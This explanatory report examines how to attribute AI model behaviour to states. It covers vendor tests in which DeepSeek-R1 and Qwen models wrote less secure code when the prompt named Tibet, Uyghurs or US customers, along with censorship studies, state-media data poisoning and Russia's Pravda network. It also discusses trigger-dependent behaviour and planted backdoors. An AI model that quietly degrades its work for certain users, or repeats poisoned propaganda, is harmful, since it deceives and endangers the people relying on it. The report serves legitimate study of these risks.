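# How to judge claims that a state has shaped an AI model's behaviour

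## What does it mean to say that a state has shaped a model?

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published a test of DeepSeek-R1, a large language model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the model wrote code with severe security flaws 19% of the time when the prompt contained no political cue, and 27.2% when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. What would have to be true for the Chinese government to be responsible for that difference?

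Security firms, rival AI companies and universities have published many findings that a state is responsible for how a model behaves, mostly about Chinese models but also about American ones. "Responsible" can mean anything from a ministry telling a company in writing what its model must do to a model merely having learned from government-controlled newspapers.

### Where a model's behaviour comes from

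A language model produces text one piece at a time. Each piece depends on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are numbers that its developer sets during training. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion of them.

Most of the training is pretraining. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model slightly better at predicting the next piece of text. At this stage the model picks up opinions and habits from regularities in the text, not from anything written down for it, so the choice of text matters a great deal. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes developers who applied extra filters to Russian-language web pages because they reasoned that Russian law suppresses one side of certain topics, leaving mostly the state's side for a web crawler to collect.

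Post-training comes next. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, or has people or other models pick the better of two answers, and adjusts the weights towards the preferred kind. The model's politeness comes largely from this stage, as do most of its refusals. Post-training can also cause unintended changes, because the model uses the same weights for every subject, so training on one can change its behaviour on another. CrowdStrike's researchers think this is a plausible explanation for their result. Training DeepSeek-R1 to follow Chinese content rules may have led it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, including bad code. This report uses "compliance side effect" to mean an unintended change in behaviour that comes from training a model to obey content rules.

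Two other things affect a model's behaviour without changing its weights. One is the system prompt, an instruction that whoever runs the model places before the user's words, for example that the assistant works for a bank and should stick to banking. The other is filters, separate software that blocks some questions or deletes some answers. Companies that offer a model through an app or a programming interface often use them. Operators can change either quickly, and outsiders see only the result.

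A model's answers may reveal little about who shaped them, as a case from the United States shows. On 29 September 2026 the US government opened a chatbot on its website America.gov. Asked about fraud in the 2020 election, it answered that federal assessments had found none on a scale that changed the outcome. A day later it declined to answer the same question. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), a report from the AFP news agency, said it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. Fortune ran Weissert's *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026) under a headline that attributes the change to the White House. A change within a day suggests a new instruction or filter more than new training. But nobody can tell from the chatbot's answers who asked for the change, even though the government itself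 ran the service.

If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its weights, a tester can avoid the developer's filters entirely. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a model runs outside its developer's app and programming interface. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 this way for that reason. Any filters DeepSeek uses stayed on its servers, and CrowdStrike wrote the system prompts itself, so a consistent difference between two sets of answers had to come from how the weights respond to CrowdStrike's prompts. This method doesn't show how DeepSeek's app behaves, and it doesn't by itself separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, since both shape the same weights.

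### Five claims that need different evidence

Someone who says that China made this model write bad code for Tibetans is making five claims at once.

1. The behaviour occurs. The model really does write weaker code in some circumstances, and the difference is neither chance nor a fault in the grading. Repeated runs and careful grading can settle this.
2. The behaviour depends on a political cue. The tester has to hold the programming task fixed and vary the cue, and should also try cues that are just as odd but have no politics in them. A word or phrase that changes a model's behaviour although it is irrelevant to the task is a trigger. If a mention of a Peruvian football club does as much harm as a mention of Tibet, the trigger is not political.
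3. The cause lies in the weights. Running the downloaded model without the developer's filters is the natural test.
4. The behaviour follows from choices that people made under state rules or state influence. This takes evidence about training: which texts went in, which answers the developer rewarded, or how a sister model behaves that skipped the step under suspicion.
5. The state ordered this behaviour. This takes evidence about people, such as a document, a witness, a payment or an intercepted message.

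These claims don't quite form a sequence in which each depends on the one before. For example, a government could order a behaviour that the company then builds into a filter, without involving the model's weights at all.

Most of the trouble starts when people infer a political cause from a political cue. The Meta Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content, put seven kinds of request for political criticism to ten commercial models, as a user in Australia might. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the models were much more willing to criticise the authorities in places such as Japan and the UK than those in China, Saudi Arabia or Thailand, where the law restricts such criticism. This is decent evidence for the first two claims, but the board could not determine the cause. It suggested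 that the models had absorbed biases from their training data, or that companies had weighed their legal risks. Since the ten included models from the US companies Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, the law of the developer's home country cannot fully explain the difference.

### Direction, requirement and influence

A government can be involved in a model's behaviour in at least three ways.

State direction means that a government ordered or arranged the specific behaviour. It need not be secret or sinister. On 2 January 2026, India's technology ministry wrote to X about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (The Tribune, *MeitY writes to X over "misuse of Grok AI" for obscene content*). The ministry told X to prevent the generation of obscene and sexually explicit content and to report on its compliance within 72 hours (China Daily, *India orders X Corp to curb obscene content from Grok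 AI chatbot*, 2026). If xAI then made Grok refuse such requests because of the letter, a government directed those refusals, and the letter is public evidence of it.

State requirement means that a law or regulator obliges developers to produce a general kind of behaviour. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services are an example. Article 4.1, which CrowdStrike cites, obliges services to "adhere to core socialist values", and the rules also prohibit content that could incite subversion or undermine national unity. Meinhardt and colleagues write that such restrictions shape developers' work from cleaning training data to the last stages of training. The developer still decides how to comply. If the weaker code is a side effect of compliance, it results from a state requirement without any state direction, and no official needs to have considered software for Tibet.

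State influence means that a government affected the model indirectly, for instance through the text that the developer trained it on. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues took Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 13b, which had relatively little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese to questions about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers. A developer that Beijing does not regulate could get the same effect by collecting Chinese web pages without checking them closely. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence on commercial models has so far been indirect and unintentional.

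International law draws a similar line. Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility (2001), written for the United Nations, the conduct of private persons counts as an act of a state if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The commission's commentary, reproduced in the case-law database of the African human-rights institute IHRDA, limits this to cases in which the state directed or controlled the specific operation. The leading case concerned the contras, rebels whom the United States supported in Nicaragua in the 1980s. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support, but declined to treat everything the contras did as American conduct, because their dependence on that support was not enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later required only "overall control" of an armed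 group, but this still meant taking part in planning and supervision as well as providing money and equipment. The analogy is loose, but a general content law seems too weak a link under either test to make insecure code for Tibet an act of the Chinese state.

One can object that this is too strict for policy. In *Beyond Attribution*, Healey (2012) argued that policymakers responding to cyberattacks may need to know who is to blame more than who carried them out, and proposed a spectrum of state responsibility. The spectrum runs from "state-prohibited" to "state-integrated", according to TaoSecurity's *Spectrum of State Responsibility* (2012). By Healey's reasoning, a government might bear some blame for the accidental effects of its content law. That may well be right, but a judgement about blame is not evidence that anyone ordered those effects.

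### How far a test result moves each claim

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the gap between these claims visible. It is simplest with odds, which express a chance as a ratio: a 20% chance is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before considering the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the evidence looks.

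The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 20 of every 100 comparable models write weaker code after a political cue, and that a state ordered this in 1 of those 20. Suppose also that a test comes out positive for 90% of the models with this flaw and 1% of those without it. The real base rate, meaning how often such claims turn out to be true, is harder to determine.

If a model tests positive, the likelihood ratio for the claim that it has the flaw is 90 to 1. So the prior odds of 1 to 4 become 90 to 4, a chance of about 96%.

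The prior odds that a state ordered the flaw are 1 to 99. A model with an ordered flaw tests positive 90% of the time, but the other 99 models test positive about 18% of the time, because 19 of them have the same flaw for other reasons. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 5, which makes the posterior odds about 5 to 99, or a chance of just under 5%.

Then the tester repeats the whole exercise, with fresh prompts and independent errors, and gets a second positive result:

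| Claim | Before testing | After one positive test | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes weaker code after the cue | 20% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| A state ordered it | 1% | 4.8% | 5.0% |

The second test multiplies the odds of the flaw by another 90, but the odds of an order by only about 1.05. Repeating the test cannot raise the chance of an order above 5%, because in 19 of 20 flawed models the flaw has some other cause, and those models give the same results. Tests of this kind can therefore show almost conclusively that the behaviour occurs, but after that, more of them barely help to establish whether it was ordered.

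Much depends on the number 19. If accidents like this almost never happened, one positive test would be strong evidence of an order. Anyone who reads CrowdStrike's result as proof of state direction is in effect assuming that such accidents are that rare. If they are more common, showing state direction requires evidence that an order would produce and an accident would not, such as a leaked instruction or a flaw that only the holder of a particular secret key could exploit.

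CrowdStrike's researchers wrote that they lacked the information to assess the cause, and they thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model specifically to write insecure code. If DeepSeek had, that would be a planted backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour deliberately trained into a model and set off by a trigger. Meinhardt and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that there was no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors in advanced AI systems.

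### Why vendors run most of the tests

Most of the public tests of this kind come from vendors, here meaning companies that sell security products or competing models, partly because the tests are expensive. CrowdStrike sent 30,250 prompts to each model it tested and used another language model to grade the answers, and a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 needs a server with several expensive chips to run. Vendors also have useful expertise and access. Security firms employ people whose job is to look for flaws in code, and their products already run on customers' machines, where they can monitor other software. An AI company can monitor the traffic on its own service.

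Vendors also publish quickly. CrowdStrike published ten months after DeepSeek released the model. Waight and colleagues submitted their paper to *Nature* in October 2024, and the journal accepted it in April 2026. By then the models in their main audits, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, were old, and the team reran three of its six studies on newer models for the project's website.

The secrecy of training data probably affects what kind of evidence the public gets more than anything else does. Few developers, even among those that release their weights, publish their training data and code, as Meinhardt and colleagues note. Waight and colleagues would ideally have retrained a large model on different mixes of text and compared the results. But they did not know how developers had trained the commercial models, and repeated training from scratch costs far too much, so they used a small open-weight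 model as a stand-in. They could not say how closely it resembled the commercial models.

Vendors face the same obstacle, but it limits them less. A finding that a product writes weaker code after certain words is useful to customers whatever the cause, so a vendor can publish it without establishing the cause. The public record therefore contains a fair amount about what models do and which words trigger it, much less about the training choices behind it, and very little about any state orders. The Chinese authorities may know more because, as CrowdStrike notes, Chinese law requires AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to them.

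## Where is state influence on models already well established?

The strongest public evidence of a state's effect on language models concerns political censorship, because China publishes its content rules for AI services. Anyone can use these rules to work out which questions a compliant model should avoid, and then ask them. There is also good evidence, including an experiment, that state media affect models through their training data.

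### From a law to a pass mark

Article 4 of the Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023, prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before opening the service to the public. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, cite CAC figures showing that 238 services completed this process in 2024.

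In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document that gave engineers specific ways to test a model for "core socialist values". It became the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. A second bank must hold at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. A third must hold at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of these.

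A model that refuses everything about Chinese politics fails, so developers have a reason to train models to give approved answers as well as to refuse.

The CAC also checks compliance after launch. Between April and July 2025 it ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology", and Pan and Xu quote from its public account of the results. The company BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and others, including 360, improved the software that blocks politically sensitive and pornographic material. This evidence is unusually direct because a regulator named the companies and the parts of their systems they changed. The case comes close to state direction, although the account doesn't show whether officials specified the changes or only demanded better results.

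### Do Chinese models refuse more?

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, some in 2023 and others in 2025. They drew the topics from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and individually blocked pages of Chinese-language Wikipedia. They asked each model each question 100 times.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave some false answers. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American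 range.

Besides the rules, the gap might arise because Chinese models are less capable or because their developers want different things from them. If so, the models should also do badly on harmless questions. Pan and Xu chose 30 less sensitive topics and checked on Baidu, a censored search engine, that information about them was available in China. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these topics, which is strong evidence against a general weakness.

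The models may instead have learned to avoid these subjects from Chinese text, which decades of censorship have stripped of much political material. If so, they should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. They did, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. I give this comparison less weight than the one with harmless questions, because a company that trains its model to follow Chinese rules may do much of that training in Chinese, which would also produce a language gap.

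The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested dates from before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused least of the four, which is a further hint that regulation increased refusals. But ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its openness, and Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. They also tested the models through the companies' programming interfaces, so filters on the companies' servers might account for some refusals.

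Comparisons between countries have a problem that more questions cannot fix, which is that there are few models to compare. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes a comparison of four Chinese and four American models on 116 requests, half of them political and half harmful in other ways but of similar severity. To judge whether a gap is due to chance, one can ask how often an equally large gap would appear if the labels "Chinese" and "American" were shuffled among the models. There are 70 ways to give four of eight models the Chinese label:

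8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

Even if the true labels produce the largest gap of any arrangement, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 70, or 1.4%, and asking more questions cannot lower it. Pan and Xu's nine models allow 126 arrangements, but the five American models come from just two families, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT, so they are hardly five independent examples.

Similar patterns appear outside China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates on questions about political figures asked in Russian. The paper counted some answers as refusals only because the model said it did not know the person, so refusal rates can overstate censorship.

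### Censorship in DeepSeek's weights

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied the political censorship that persists in DeepSeek-R1 when it runs without the company's filters.

The researchers first had to separate Chinese political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. They tried an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects on OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which censored about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful and merely had a Chinese setting. A tester who ran that set on DeepSeek alone would have badly overestimated its political censorship.

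So the team built a new set of prompts. They took topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, collected questions from Reddit and Twitter, and had GPT-4o write others. They discarded any prompt that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, then kept only those that R1 censored, which left about 10,030.

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these prompts the reasoning was empty. The model then gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused outright in the other 2.7%. One would expect roughly this from a developer whose model has to pass a test that penalises both forbidden answers and excessive refusals, though Naseh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

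R1 censored all of these prompts in English because the team had selected them for that reason, so the 100% rate doesn't measure how often R1 censors sensitive prompts. The selection also makes the comparison of languages hard to interpret, because no language could have a higher rate than English. R1 censored the translated prompts 99.6% of the time in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. A fresh set of 2,880 questions, 30 for each of 96 sensitive topics, gives a better measure because the team did not select them by R1's response. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics, and more than 90% of the questions on 86 of them.

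Comparing R1 with related models reveals more about the cause. DeepSeek built R1 and its general-purpose model V3 from the same pretrained model, but V3 censored only 13.4% of the 10,030 prompts. Choosing the prompts by R1's behaviour exaggerates the gap somewhat, but is very unlikely to explain most of it, given how R1 did on the fresh questions. Since the two models share their pretraining, the difference probably comes from what DeepSeek did afterwards.

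DeepSeek also released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training existing models on text generated by R1. Four were based on Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and two on Meta's Llama. None censored more than 0.3% of the prompts. If training on a lot of Chinese text were enough to produce R1's stock answers, the versions based on Qwen should give them too.

A few dozen censored examples can be enough to produce such behaviour. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus some censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 such answers, the model censored its replies to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also became more likely to censor other Chinese political subjects, and it sometimes skipped its reasoning on science questions. This small experiment shows that training on one political subject can affect unrelated ones, which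 a compliance side effect requires, but it does not show whether code gets worse.

The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) found something similar in finished products. When asked about sensitive subjects such as human rights or ethnic minorities in other countries, Moonshot's Kimi switched to Chinese Communist Party messages in about a third of its answers, and DeepSeek did so in about a quarter.

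Censorship does not always pass from one model to the next, however. The American company CTGT trained a model for financial work on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, each made up of a question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the new model did not inherit the censorship. CTGT sells customised models and tested only one pair of models, but its result fits what Naseh and colleagues found in DeepSeek's own distilled models. A likely reason is that the training text contained few political answers to copy.

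### The US government's measurements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has also measured how closely Chinese models follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. In September 2025 it compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* states that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American ones.

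The percentages behind such a ratio matter. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The test used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, so the filters on DeepSeek's own service cannot explain the result.

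These figures are far below Pan and Xu's refusal rates, but the two don't conflict. CAISI counted the talking points that a model endorsed, so refusals didn't add to its count.

CAISI repeated the exercise with Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, released in December 2025, reports agreement with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set by then, so the 26% is not directly comparable with V3.1's 12%.

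Later evaluations contain no such numbers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) covers the model's abilities and cost, and NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) adds security and safeguards but has no section on censorship. In August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary about the omission. He pointed out that the administration's own AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and publish the results as appropriate (Khanna, 2026).

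CAISI also has an interest in the outcome. In its announcement of the DeepSeek evaluation, the commerce secretary said that American AI "dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. That is a reason to want the questions and answers made public, but CAISI's findings point in the same direction as those of the university studies.

### State media in the training data

Chinese content rules cannot explain why American models also give more favourable answers about the Chinese government in Chinese. Waight and colleagues, who ran the training experiment described above, base their case on six studies, and the links between the studies matter more than any single result.

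The researchers first looked for government text in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages used for training. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long sequences of words with articles that the state had scripted or selected for an official app. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the matching documents in the data.

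State media can make up a much higher share of web data in small languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports a share of up to 17.8% in Uyghur.

The training data of commercial models are secret, so Waight and colleagues tested these models for signs of memorisation. They gave the models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media and checked whether the models could finish them. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. This suggests that the state media text was probably in their training data.

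The experiment with Llama 2 tests whether such text changes answers. Its comparison groups are its most useful feature, because Chinese text of any kind might make a model friendlier to the Chinese government. The team also trained copies of the model on random Chinese web pages and on state-controlled news that the government had not scripted, matched to the scripted news by topic and date. All three made the answers more favourable, but scripted news did so most. After 64,000 documents, the copy trained on random web pages still called China an autocracy when asked directly, as the original model had, while the copy trained on scripted news denied it and called China a democracy.

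This is the best evidence so far that a state can affect a model without any authority over its developer, because the researchers changed the training text themselves and measured the result. But Llama 2 had seen little Chinese beforehand, so 6,400 articles may have affected it more than they would affect a model trained on vast amounts of Chinese. The researchers also added the articles at the end of pretraining, whereas a commercial developer would normally mix them in with the rest of the training data.

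To see whether commercial models behave as the experiment predicts, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that nine assistants could compare them without knowing which language each prompt was in. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by guessing. These questions were a negative control, a test where the suspected cause is absent and no effect should appear. The result rules out the possibility that answers to Chinese prompts simply sound more positive about everything.

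The same thing happens in other languages. Across 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language, the less free the press was, the more favourable models' answers about the government were in the local language relative to English. Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports on his personal site, solomonmg, that newer models show the same pattern. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation alone would prove little, because countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, but it is stronger evidence alongside the experiment, which provides a mechanism.

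Messing also ranked nine current models by how favourable they were to China. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable in both Chinese and English. State media in Chinese training text would mostly affect answers in Chinese, so a strong tilt in English as well suggests an additional cause, quite possibly DeepSeek's own post-training.

### The dispute over Russia's Pravda network

Waight and colleagues mostly studied text written for human readers, but Russia may be producing text for machines. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that about a third of leading chatbots' answers repeated false claims from Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network at about 150 sites, which published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from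 Russian state media, officials and friendly influencers.

Few people seem to read the sites. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of them. Publishing on this scale for so few people makes more sense if the text is meant for software. Another group, the American Sunlight Project, had already warned in February that the network appeared to target chatbots, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). This tactic is called LLM grooming.

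Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. From Manchester and Bern, they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about claims linked to the Kremlin. Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to websites linked to Kremlin disinformation, according to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

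Much of the gap comes from what the testers asked. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, an opinion piece critical of NewsGuard, says that two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either tried to provoke a falsehood or presented one as fact. It adds that NewsGuard counted answers as disinformation even when they cautioned that the claim was unverified, and would not release its prompts.

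A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the mix of prompts can matter. Suppose that chatbots repeat a false claim in 47% of answers to loaded prompts but in only 5% of answers to neutral questions. If two-thirds of the prompts are loaded, the overall rate is:

(2/3 × 47%) + (1/3 × 5%) = 33%

A tester who asked only neutral questions would report 5% for the same chatbots. The real studies also differed in their chatbots, dates and scoring, so prompts may not fully explain the gap between the two headline figures, but both figures can be accurate.

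Loaded prompts are better for testing whether chatbots help propagandists write convincing lies. Neutral prompts are closer to what an ordinary person would type when checking a rumour, and for predicting what that person will read I find the lower figure more useful, though it rests on only 13 prompts.

Neither figure shows that Russia has changed any model's weights. Many chatbots search the web before answering, so they can repeat a Pravda article that no developer used for training. This is most likely on subjects where searches turn up few legitimate sources, which researchers call data voids (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). Alyukov and colleagues argue that such gaps explain the references they found better than manipulation does. A simple check would be to repeat the questions with web search switched off. If the false claims disappear, they came from the search results.

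The network could still be an attempt at manipulation, even if it mostly fails. The large number of articles and the lack of readers are evidence of what it is for, but how well it works has to be judged from the chatbots' answers.

### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States also has a state requirement, Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. Under it, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to keep out.

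The order is much narrower than China's rules. It applies to what the government buys, so a company that doesn't want federal contracts can ignore it. But a company that wants them might change the model it sells to everyone, because maintaining two versions costs money.

It is unclear whether any company has done so, and no public audit appears to isolate the order's effect. A rightward shift in American models after July 2025 would not be enough to show that the order caused it, because companies also change their models' political behaviour for their own reasons. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones, and xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's software had steered it towards a particular political topic. American models also differ from one another to begin with. In *Large language models reflect the ideology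 of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found significant differences among the American ones on progressive values.

A better test would compare the model versions a company sells to the government with those it sells to the public, before and after the order. Contracts or internal instructions that mention the order would be even stronger evidence.

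### Which claims the evidence supports

The evidence for the five claims that the previous section separated is uneven.

| Evidence | Occurs | Political cue | In the weights | State rules or influence | Specific order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu on censorship | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Probably rules | Not shown |
| Naseh and colleagues on DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably rules, through post-training | Not shown |
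| CAISI on DeepSeek and Kimi | Yes | Partly tested | Yes for DeepSeek | Not tested | Not shown |
| Waight and colleagues on state media | Yes | Yes | Yes in Llama 2 | Influence shown in Llama 2, probable in commercial models | Not shown |
| Tests of the Pravda network | Yes, at disputed rates | Not tested | Not shown | Attempt likely, effect on training not shown | Not shown |
| The US procurement order | No effect shown | Not tested | Not tested | Requirement public, effect unknown | Not shown |

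The fourth claim is strong for political censorship in Chinese models because several kinds of evidence agree: a public rule, a regulator that enforces it, a matching pattern of refusals, and a comparison of sister models that points to post-training. The CAC's account of its 2025 campaign comes closest to supporting the fifth claim, but it concerns data sources and filters at other companies.

None of this automatically applies to insecure code. The rules give a Chinese developer a reason to train a model to avoid discussing Tibet, but no reason to train it to write worse software for Tibetans.

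## What do the vendor tests of insecure code show?

Three companies have reported that Chinese models write less secure code for customers the Chinese government dislikes. Their tests are similar. The tester gives a model the same programming task repeatedly, changing only the customer named in the system prompt, and counts the security flaws in the resulting code.

CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. In the system prompt, it told DeepSeek-R1 that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Most versions of the prompt added a kind of customer ("for a financial institution"), a political or geographical phrase ("run by Uyghurs"), or both. CrowdStrike tried 121 versions, including one with no additions, and ran every task five times with each, for 250 answers per version.

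In late May 2026 the American defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton published a broader test, *What's in America's Code?*, which covers more than 2,800 trials of four Chinese models (Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one American model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6). In its best-known result, Qwen3-Coder produced 130% more vulnerabilities when the customer was a US government agency.

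The third test came in October 2026 from Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies models for its clients. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes how Hirundo had a small version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, which lets users sign up, log in and store a secret. The model built 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. It built another 380 from neutral prompts, half of which mentioned a local football fan club and half of which mentioned nobody. Hirundo then attacked the apps with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark.

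### How large are the gaps?

CrowdStrike wrote that politically sensitive topics raise the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50%, and VentureBeat reported that DeepSeek-R1 generates "up to 50% more insecure code". The rate of severe flaws was 19% for the plain prompt and 27.2% for a prompt about an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative rise of 43% and an absolute rise of 8.2 percentage points, or about one extra flawed answer in every 12. For comparison, Lawfare reports a rate of 16% for a Western open model given a prompt without any cue.

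Each rate comes from a limited number of answers, so the gap between two of them is uncertain. If the rates are p₁ and p₂, and they come from n₁ and n₂ answers, a 95% interval for the gap is roughly:

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

If CrowdStrike's 19% also comes from 250 answers, its gap is 8.2 ± 7.4 points. Luria's summary gives relative increases of 19%, 28% and 27% for Hirundo. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, gives the underlying rates, though only as "nearly half" against "about a third" for the Hong Kong group. Rates of about 46% and 36% fit both that description and the 28% increase.

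| Test and type of flaw | Comparison customer | Sensitive customer | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, severe flaw | None: 19% | Industrial control system in Tibet: 27.2% | 8 | 1 to 16 |
| Hirundo, at least one attack works | Chinese defence contractor: 59% | US defence contractor: 70% | 11 | 1 to 21 |
| Hirundo, any user can read all secrets | Neutral: about 36% | Hong Kong democracy group: about 46% | 10 | 1 to 19 |
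| Hirundo, at least one attack works despite a security instruction | Neutral: 59% | US defence contractor: 74% | 15 | 2 to 28 |

All four intervals narrowly exclude zero, so the data are compatible with both large effects and effects too small for most users to care about. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that even the better-served customers in Hirundo's test got an app that failed more than half the time. A login system built with this model therefore needs a security review, whoever the customer is.

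The table has no row for Booz Allen because the company has not published the rates behind its 130% figure. That figure is the increase in a "vulnerability score", and the company shows the absolute scores only in a chart without values. A rise of 130% could mean going from 1 flaw per program to 2.3, or from 0.1 to 0.23.

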